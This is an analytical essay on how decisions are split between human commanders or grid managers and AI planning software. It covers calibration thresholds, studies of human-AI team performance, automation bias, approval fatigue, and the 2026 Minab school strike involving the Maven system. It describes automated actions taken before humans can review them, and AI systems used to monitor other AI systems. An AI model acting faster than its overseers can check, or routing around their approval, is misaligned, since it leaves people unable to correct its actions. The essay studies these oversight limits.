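Acting on a prediction is better on average than not acting when the probability of the event is above F/(F + H), where F is the harm done by acting on a false alarm and H is the harm that acting prevents when the prediction is right. White recommends near-certainty before acting in an ambiguous crisis and a lower threshold in fast defensive operations. This fits the formula, because acting on a false alarm in a crisis might start a war, which makes F very large.

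The formula only works if the software's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that events it rates as 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. White proposes that teams try to deceive their own systems to find weaknesses, and that the default response to uncertainty be restrained. He also wants commanders to pick some machine plans at random and have their staffs reconstruct the reasoning by hand, so that people can still check it.

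| Design | Who sets the goal | Who generates plans | Who chooses | Who can stop execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | Supervisor | Supervisor, while the computer fills in details | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Human command, machine control | Commander | Software | Commander | No separate recall step, but units report back on set conditions |
| Interactive planning | Commander | Language model, with the commander's corrections | Commander | Commander, through ordinary orders |
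| Synthesized command and control (opinion article) | Commanders and designers, in advance | Software | Software, within built-in limits | Mainly the built-in limits |
| Synthesized command and control (August 2026) | Commander | Software, within set limits | Commander | Commander, as supervisor |
| Predict-act | Commander, in advance | Software | Software, once it passes the threshold | Automatic circuit breakers, and people if there is time |

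Most of the newer proposals cover stopping a plan in much less detail than choosing one. Stopping is difficult in a system of systems because the parts depend on each other. If a coalition recalls its tankers halfway through an operation, the fighters relying on them may run out of fuel. Before the operation starts, someone therefore has to prepare a separate plan for stopping it safely.

### One storm decision in two designs

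Suppose a river is rising towards a substation that supplies the hospital and 40,000 homes. If the storm manager shuts the substation down and the river floods it, the homes will lose power for 24 hours while crews clean and dry the equipment. If the river floods it while it is live, the equipment will fail and repairs will take 72 hours. If the manager shuts it down and there is no flood, the homes will lose power for six hours unnecessarily.

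The forecast gives a 20 percent chance of a flood. Shutting down the substation would therefore leave each home without power for an average of 9.6 hours (0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 6). Leaving it on would lead to an average of 14.4 hours without power (0.2 × 72), so shutting down is better.

Under "human command, machine control", the manager tells the software at six in the evening to reconnect as many homes as possible by morning, but requires it to keep the hospital on grid power all night. Seven of the eight crews are in contact, and the manager makes five available and holds two in reserve. The software soon offers three plans, which differ in where the crews go first. All three leave the substation on, because shutting it down would cut the hospital's grid power.

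The manager makes the final choice, but that choice no longer includes the most important question, which is whether to protect the hospital's grid supply. The manager settled that an hour earlier, perhaps without thinking of the river. If they remember that the hospital has a generator and two days' fuel, they can drop the rule and run the software again. The software could make this easier by also showing the best plan that breaks each rule. The manager would then see that protecting the hospital's grid supply leaves each home without power for an average of 4.8 hours longer.

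In the predict-act version, the utility chose a threshold in the spring. A false alarm loses six hours and a justified shutdown saves 48, so the threshold is 6/(6 + 48), or about 11 percent. The forecast passes that threshold in the middle of the night, and the software shuts the substation down before anyone reads the alert. Restarting takes six hours, so a veto afterwards does little good. With these figures, the software has done better than the manager who kept the hospital rule.

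But suppose the utility bought a mobile substation over the summer, and it can restore power 30 hours after a flood. A justified shutdown now saves only six hours, so the threshold should be 50 percent. If nobody updates it, the software still shuts the substation down at 20 percent, which leaves each home without power for an average of 9.6 hours instead of six. A manager on duty that night might have remembered the new equipment.

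### What works and what is only announced

Power grids have divided decisions between people and software for decades. PJM coordinates the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Power station owners submit offers stating how much electricity they can supply and at what price. About every five minutes, a program finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading the lines, and a dispatcher approves the result before it goes to the stations. Faster software adjusts some of the stations every few seconds without human approval, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Whether a person takes part in a decision depends largely on how much time there is.

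The power stations' offers resemble the units' replies in human command, machine control, and owners keep their independence in both. But the grid is an easier case because its goal is stable, its physics is well understood, and the dispatcher can see within minutes whether the demand forecast was right. We can't infer from the grid how well the same division of work would serve a military campaign, where an enemy is trying to mislead the software.

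The US military also uses the Maven Smart System, its main AI system for command and control. It grew out of a project that began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone footage. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the results. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley told Congress as head of the Pentagon's AI office that Maven has more than 50,000 users. He also credited Maven and a related data platform with faster targeting in the war with Iran, but gave two figures, from days to seconds and from weeks to hours, which may refer to different steps. Both figures are the Pentagon's own, and neither measures whether the decisions were good.

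In Parasuraman's terms, Maven mainly automates the gathering and analysis of information. Palantir, which builds Maven, maintains that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The report also describes a letter in which the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a programme of record, which brings stable long-term funding. He expected the change to take effect by the end of September 2026.

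Agent Network would automate more of the selecting. The Pentagon launched it on June 25, 2026, so that software agents could analyse data and recommend courses of action, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The aim is to embed the agents in systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In the Department of War's launch release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise that the agents will scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", but will not select or strike targets on their own.

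Much of this is still a plan. *Organization*, a web page of the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), gives a timeline in which the project starts with a framework for agents and deploys the first targeting agents "within the first year". The launch release promises rigorous testing but contains no results. It also doesn't explain how the agents will decide which options a commander sees, or how a commander could stop a plan that is under way.

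The project also covers more than the release suggests. CDAO describes it as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which includes the strike. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

The US Army's cyber command shows how a machine's delegated authority, the range of actions it may take without human approval, could grow. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that a person is still in the loop for all of the agents' work. His staff watch how the agents perform, retrain them when necessary and decide task by task what they may do alone. Clark and his colleagues expected commanders to learn to trust planning software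 in much the same way.

This is sensible, but as in air traffic control, even a long record without errors is weak evidence about rare errors. Supervisors also learn almost nothing from it about kinds of tasks that are new to the agent.

### Which choices should people keep?

People can't make every choice in a large operation, so they need a way to pick out the ones that matter most. Eric Van den Steen, an economist at Harvard Business School, offers one in *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2017), which defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides, or forces, the others. By this definition, a choice is strategic if many others depend on it, whatever the rank of the person who makes it.

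In the storm, whether to shut down the substation is a strategic choice because it would change nearly every crew's work. Keeping two crews in reserve is also a strategic choice. The order in which a crew repairs two streets usually affects little else, so a manager can safely leave it to software. A small set of strategic choices is also easier to hold in working memory, so a manager is more likely to make four of them well than to check 300 plans well.

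The definition also shows that some settings that look technical are strategic choices. The 11 percent threshold, the hospital's weight of 5,000 homes and the rule about its grid supply guide many later decisions. If a supplier sets them as defaults and nobody at the utility reviews them, the supplier is deciding part of the utility's strategy. People should therefore make these choices deliberately and review them whenever the equipment or the situation changes.

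Van den Steen's definition doesn't cover everything that people should decide. The decision to strike a single building may guide no other choices, but the strike can kill people and nobody can reverse it. Irreversible harm is a separate reason to have people make a decision.

A decision's importance can also change during an operation. A road that was one of several routes to the substation in the afternoon may be the only one by midnight, and how soon crews clear it then affects everyone. If the software has authority over road clearance, it needs instructions to alert the manager when that happens. In a system of systems, the road may also belong to a road authority that has never seen the utility's plan. That authority could then make the choice that guides the whole recovery, regardless of how work is divided inside the storm room.

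## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

In experiments, people with AI usually decide better than people without it, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. These results only partly support the assumption behind most designs for human-AI teams, which is that having a person approve or correct a machine planner's proposals leads to better decisions than the machine would make alone.

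### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the results. On average, the human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

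The better of the person and the AI is a demanding standard, since a manager may not know in advance which that is. Choosing the better one after seeing the results also slightly overstates its performance when the two are close, as in the optimizer's curse. But the gap is large enough to matter. If only performance counted, the people running these systems would on average have done better to find out which was stronger and rely on that one alone.

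The result depended on the task. Teams scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing from a fixed set of answers, and 0.19 above when creating something, such as a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Planning involves both kinds, because drafting a course of action is a creation task and picking one of three drafts is a decision.

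Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Where people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments illustrates this with two tasks in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the teams 69 percent. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the teams 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

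Most of these experiments predate current AI models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found nearly the same pattern. Teams of people and AI scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

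The newer analysis has weaknesses of its own. Only 171 of its comparisons included results for the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the models in it are probably a year or more behind the best ones.

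Both analyses suggest that it helps to divide the work between people and AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice on the whole problem and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show much. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better than those that did not, both when compared with people alone and when compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is a correlation, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

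These averages leave out work that neither people nor AI can do alone, because researchers can calculate the shortfall only for tasks the AI can do entirely by itself. Such work is common in a system of systems. For example, an AI planner may produce the best schedule for a storm, but somebody has to persuade the road authority to follow it.

### When does checking help?

A simple model shows why review can improve a weak machine and make a strong one worse. Let a be the probability that the machine's answer is right. The reviewer rejects a wrong answer with probability d, and then replaces it with a right one with probability r. The reviewer also makes the opposite mistake, replacing a right answer with a wrong one, with probability f. The team's accuracy is

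a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dr

Suppose the reviewer notices half of the machine's wrong answers (d = 0.5), repairs 80 percent of the ones they notice (r = 0.8) and spoils 5 percent of the right answers (f = 0.05). If the machine is right 70 percent of the time, as in the DASH-2 case with the faulty algorithm, review raises accuracy to 78.5 percent. If the machine is right 97 percent of the time, which was the share of viable plans from the best tool in DASH-3, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 93 percent.

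Review helps only if the machine's accuracy, a, is below dr/(dr + f), which is about 89 percent here. As the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. At 97 percent accuracy, review does harm if this reviewer spoils more than about one right answer in 80.

The model also fits the two tasks with the same AI. People must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors on the birds to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 percent. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors.

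However, accuracy gives every error the same weight. In 1,000 decisions by the 97-percent machine, the reviewer corrects 12 of the 30 errors and changes about 48 right answers to wrong ones. Review is still worthwhile if the average corrected error would have done more than about four times as much harm as the average error the reviewer introduces. This is quite plausible in a storm room. A dispatcher who wrongly overrules the software may send a crew to the second-best site and lose an hour. The dispatcher might also catch an order to energise a line while people were working on it.

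Checking only the doubtful cases can produce better results than checking everything. Suppose a test picks out 100 of the 1,000 decisions, and these contain 20 of the 30 errors. The same reviewer would correct eight errors and spoil four right answers, raising accuracy from 97 to 97.4 percent. This depends on having a test that finds the doubtful cases, and the other ten errors would not be reviewed.

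In practice, d, r and f depend on the reviewer's skill and on whether the reviewer has enough time for each answer. A good machine may also lower d, because its remaining errors are harder to spot and people stop expecting them.

### The mosaic wargames

The meta-analyses mostly cover short tasks for individuals. CSBA's three mosaic wargames compared whole staffs, one planning by hand and the other with software, in campaigns set around 2035. In the first game, a US task force had to evacuate civilians and support a government under attack. In the second, it confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. The third and hardest game was against an advanced opponent's network of sensors and missiles in East Africa.

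The conventional team organised itself as it liked. The mosaic team, with its many small units, had a command group that set the strategy and three planning groups that each used the software. The software was a simplified stand-in for a real machine planner, in which units "bid" for tasks according to how well they could do them.

Each plan had a single score, which players relied on when choosing between plans, although CSBA says it was not a true measure of the force's capability. Players could also change the enemy's assumed strength and see how the plans changed, which helped them understand and trust the software.

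The mosaic groups planned faster, and their planning times varied less. Players regarded the software's plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them. In the third game, the conventional team took so long over its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth. But by then the gap between the teams in the number of simultaneous actions had narrowed, because returning players on the conventional team had learned to leave the details to subordinate units, which gave them some of the same benefit without any software.

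The designers measured complexity by counting the ways a force's sensors, command posts and weapons could combine. In the third game, at least three-quarters of the mosaic forces scored higher on this measure than three-quarters of the conventional ones. The score depends largely on how many components a force has. A force with two of each has eight combinations and one with four of each has 64, regardless of who plans for it. Because the enemy was scripted, the games could not test whether this complexity would confuse an opponent.

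The mosaic team lost more units in the third game, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the conventional team's. It also reached its objectives after two of the three phases, while the conventional team was still trying to reach its own in the last phase. These results came from a model in which the same choices always produce the same outcome, so they depend heavily on what the designers assumed about each unit.

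The games changed the force and the planning method together, so it is impossible to tell how much the software contributed. Separating their effects would take four teams, with each kind of force planned once by hand and once by software. CSBA itself suggests that the conventional team might have planned faster with a tool to simulate its options.

DARPA sponsored the games while promoting the idea, so they may rest on favourable scenarios and assumptions. They can still show whether officers can work with a planner and what officers find missing. Players wanted to see how the units would move, which communications a plan relied on and why each unit was in it. The games can't be used to estimate how much better a real force would perform.

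### Staffs with language models

More recent wargames have given staffs real language models, and the results are mixed. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team could use Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Earlier experiments had made the organisers wary, so they discouraged the team from using it at first. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

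The AI's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the problem after 30 minutes of play, but one member still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course. This is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. A short wait before using the AI did not prevent it, perhaps because the team had not used the time to form its own plan.

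In another exercise that month, army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor Donovan raised the question of Taiwan, and the lead facilitator had to point it out. The exercise illustrates how people and AI can miss the same thing. If the reviewer and the machine both overlook something, d is zero for that error, however carefully the reviewer checks. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, though they call their evidence anecdotal. One omission by one 2024 model is weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly as the students made it too.

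People who run such exercises often report success. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports that language models made the analysis of courses of action faster, deeper and more rigorous in an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. A second Small Wars Journal article (2026) claims that a wargame held at the college in November 2025 produced greater output. The Air Force said that AI tools made a staff's decisions seven times faster in the first DASH experiment, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

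These are mostly measures of speed and volume. In one training exercise described in Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages grew to an average of 20. The article counts this as greater depth and says the model let one officer write good guidance in fields outside his or her expertise. But a commander needs far longer to read 20 pages than three, and an officer without the relevant expertise is poorly equipped to notice the model's errors.

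The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a more systematic attempt, a November 2025 wargame that tested language models in every part of the game at once. Testing them together can show how the parts affect each other, but it makes it harder to tell which uses of AI were worthwhile. According to a War on the Rocks account of planning exercises at the US Marine Corps' staff college, the benefit depends less on the technology than on whether staffs change how they work, so a planning team that keeps its old procedures may find little use for the model. This agrees with the meta-analyses' findings on dividing the work, though neither the account nor the meta-analyses prove it.

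### Automation bias

Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, which lowers d. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which raises f.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in a military setting by having 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants saw each picture for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then received a suggestion, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told that the suggestion came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

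People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20 percent of the AI's suggestions. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident about what AI can do.

However, changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half of the suggestions were right. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were poor at the task. In the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

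Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong suggestions about 8 percent of the time and the survey group about 18 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

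Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that because it didn't randomly assign people to attend West Point. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with the public's 52 percent, and an adjustment based on five practice pictures may not fully account for that gap.

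The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. In the experiment, this information did not help people judge the suggestions, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. With a real planner it would usually be informative, so giving operators an accurate test record seems sensible.

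Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. The AI's suggestion was correct in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. Since the cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly by themselves, in many of these apparent rejections they must have kept a correct answer that matched the AI's suggestion.

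Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, give a much higher figure for automation bias, citing research in which people accepted 60 to 80 percent of automated recommendations even when these were wrong. The gap may be because participants in the aircraft test had to commit to an answer before they saw the suggestion. People are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own.

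Automation bias also depends on designers and organisations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 set of case studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers Tesla drivers, Airbus and Boeing cockpits, and two American air defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. Two accidents involving Patriot killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an error in automated aircraft identification and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

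People can also make mistakes by distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training people simply to distrust machines would therefore reduce accidents caused by too much trust but increase accidents like this one.

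A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get users to check the machine's output independently. Explanations help less reliably. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one people gained more when the AI gave explanations. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding may also increase misplaced trust among people who know little about AI.

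A storm room could apply this by having the manager write down a rough plan before opening the software's list. A large difference between the two would be a reason to look more closely at both. Writing the plan would take a few minutes, which is little in a recovery that lasts all night but may be too long when a line is about to overload.

### Do people lose the ability to plan?

Bainbridge warned that even a good reviewer may get worse without practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this warning to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. The person has to follow a fast stream of plans, actions and messages, most of which need no correction. After enough requests, people stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

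Even experienced people can trust AI too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn that careless approvals could reinforce poor work in later models, because developers often use people's reactions to a model's output for training. This is a plausible prediction more than an observed effect.

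Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and the studies they cite vary in strength. Some rely on people's own reports that they feel less engaged. Another found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding is early evidence and falls far short of showing that planners lose the ability to plan.

Studies outside planning have measured a loss of performance more directly. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 28 percent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22 percent of the patients they examined without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain part of the fall.

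In an experiment published the same year, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned Turkish school classes to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but scored 17 percent worse in an exam without it than pupils who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The pupils were learning a new skill rather than losing an existing one, so the result applies more to junior officers and new dispatchers than to their experienced colleagues.

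In military command, the claim that relying on AI weakens human judgement still rests mainly on argument. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat draw on Clausewitz's idea that good commanders can grasp a confused situation at a glance. They argue that officers develop this ability by repeatedly making independent judgements, and won't develop it if they habitually defer to software. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly expect routine reliance on AI to weaken judgement that takes a career to build. Both claims fit the research on expert intuition, but neither article measures a decline in officers' planning.

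AI could also give people more practice. The Small Wars Journal account suggests that a battalion could run wargames at its home base, with a language model supplying the daily guidance that a higher headquarters would normally give. Many officers seldom get to plan a large operation, so these wargames might give them more experience than they lose by using the software, provided they make the plans themselves.

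Suppose, in the override model, that lack of practice reduces the share of errors the reviewer notices from 50 to 30 percent, and the share of those they can repair from 80 to 50 percent. Review then raises accuracy from the machine's 70 percent to only 71 percent, instead of 78.5 percent. If the software fails completely, the loss is greater, because the same person has to produce the whole plan.

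Most of the proposed remedies involve people regularly working without AI. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to stop using AI whenever they no longer understand the plan, and to see models fail in training before relying on them in operations. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to write out the reasons for their decisions and keep a way of working without the software. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating the people who supervise agents, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important approvals. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody has yet shown how much practice a planning staff needs.

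A utility can practise by planning the response to some small storms by hand. This should sacrifice fairly little performance, because the simple priority list in Arif and colleagues' simulations fell furthest behind the best plan when damage was greatest. But a small storm gives little practice in coordinating dozens of crews from several companies, so the utility would have to simulate large storms.

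## What has happened when machines outpaced human checking?

Ten reviewers on duty at all hours have 240 hours a day between them. They can spend 14.4 minutes on each proposal if a machine planner sends them 1,000 a day, and about 86 seconds if it sends 10,000. In DASH-2, two companies' software produced more than 6,000 solutions an hour, a rate that would leave the reviewers less than six seconds for each.

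Proposals also tend to arrive in bursts. If a day's 1,000 proposals all arrive in the first six hours, ten reviewers who spend 14.4 minutes on each will have checked only 250 by then, and the last proposal will wait another 18 hours.

An organisation in this position can add reviewers, delay, delegate or check less carefully. To spend 14.4 minutes on each of 10,000 proposals a day, it needs 100 reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes at least 300 people working eight-hour shifts. If it has only ten reviewers on duty and delays the rest of the work, 9,000 proposals are left for the next day, when another 10,000 arrive. Delegating is safe only if people can tell in advance which kinds of proposal are harmless. Checking less carefully is the easiest option to slip into, because reviewers can speed up without anyone deciding that they should.

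Suppose one proposal in 100 contains a serious error, and a reviewer notices 80 percent of these errors with 14 minutes per proposal but only 30 percent with 86 seconds. If the planner's output grows tenfold, from 1,000 proposals a day to 10,000, and review time falls from 14 minutes to 86 seconds, the number of missed errors grows 35-fold, from two a day to 70.

Armed forces nevertheless hope to review more targets with fewer people. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future forces, expects its new targeting system to "shrink staff sizes and enable them to track and validate more targets". If half as many people validate twice as many targets, each target gets a quarter as much human time, unless software does part of the validation.

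Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail. Some AI companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, as Krishnan reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). This is also delegation, because the companies have handed over the checking itself.

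### The air campaign against Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. The US military called its part Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg News investigation.

Staffs used Maven to plan the strikes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven also generated and prioritised targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, but that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

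A thousand targets a day happens to match the example of ten reviewers with 14.4 minutes each, but nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. Some of the work could also be done in advance. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that fixed sites usually come from a list that Centcom has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. They said reviewers then look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

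If that last check took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours. Eleven people on duty around the clock could finish in two days. That is a small staff for the US military, so the number of targets did not by itself make a proper check impossible. But the work needs people who can read satellite images and recognise signs of civilian use, and the officials in Bloomberg's account said the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. They also said the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets.

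### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is still uncertain. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

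The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website, but American intelligence databases still listed the site as a military facility.

According to the officials in Bloomberg's account, at least one analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The New York Times (2026) suggests that nobody corrected the entry partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than on Iran's navy.

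Human reviewers would have missed this error under many approval procedures. A reviewer who compared the proposed target with the database would have found that the two matched, whether the comparison took 86 seconds or 14 minutes. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have needed another source, such as an older satellite image or the internet.

### What is known about AI's role

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, which began in March. According to Egypt Independent, the investigators gave Centcom their findings in April, and an official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further study. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon leaders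 intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but would not force its release while the Pentagon considers it incomplete.

The public therefore knows what the inquiry found about AI only through unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that faulty intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The over-reliance, they said, was that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it had not. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets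 and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

CNN's sources described the problem differently. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform did alert staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored the alerts for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program and people using another assumed that no alert meant no problem. Better software might have prevented the strike if staff had no warning, but more warnings would probably not have helped if staff ignored the ones they had.

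Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI. They told him in March that the analysts who compiled the target list had missed public information about the school, and that software comparing old and new images might well have caught the change. Reviewers could request such a comparison if they noticed something odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did. These sources are also anonymous, and some may have had reasons to defend the technology, but their account fits what is known about the database, since the wrong entry was years old.

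EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This is consistent with the explanation that people made the original mistake, because a program that ranks entries from a faulty list can recommend a faulty entry. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. No published account shows that software chose on its own to attack the school.

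Other bodies have reached conclusions about the strike without determining what AI contributed. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at another site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both judgements would apply equally to a strike planned without AI.

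Critics have gone further, though often by raising questions rather than making findings. In a letter of March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. On September 16 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of Congress, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" as a growing concern. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Minab strike supports that warning, since by all the official accounts people approved it. But the hearing dealt with military AI in general and was not an inquiry into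 this strike.

The Minab strike was one of more than a thousand on the first day. Nobody has published how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected, or how many other strikes relied on outdated entries. The strike therefore shows that a planning process with human approval can let a years-old error through, but not whether AI made such errors more or less common than in earlier wars.

### Patriot in 2003

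Human control over a fast military system had failed before, in the two fatal Patriot accidents of 2003. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report, and the British Ministry of Defence held its own inquiry into the loss of the Tornado.

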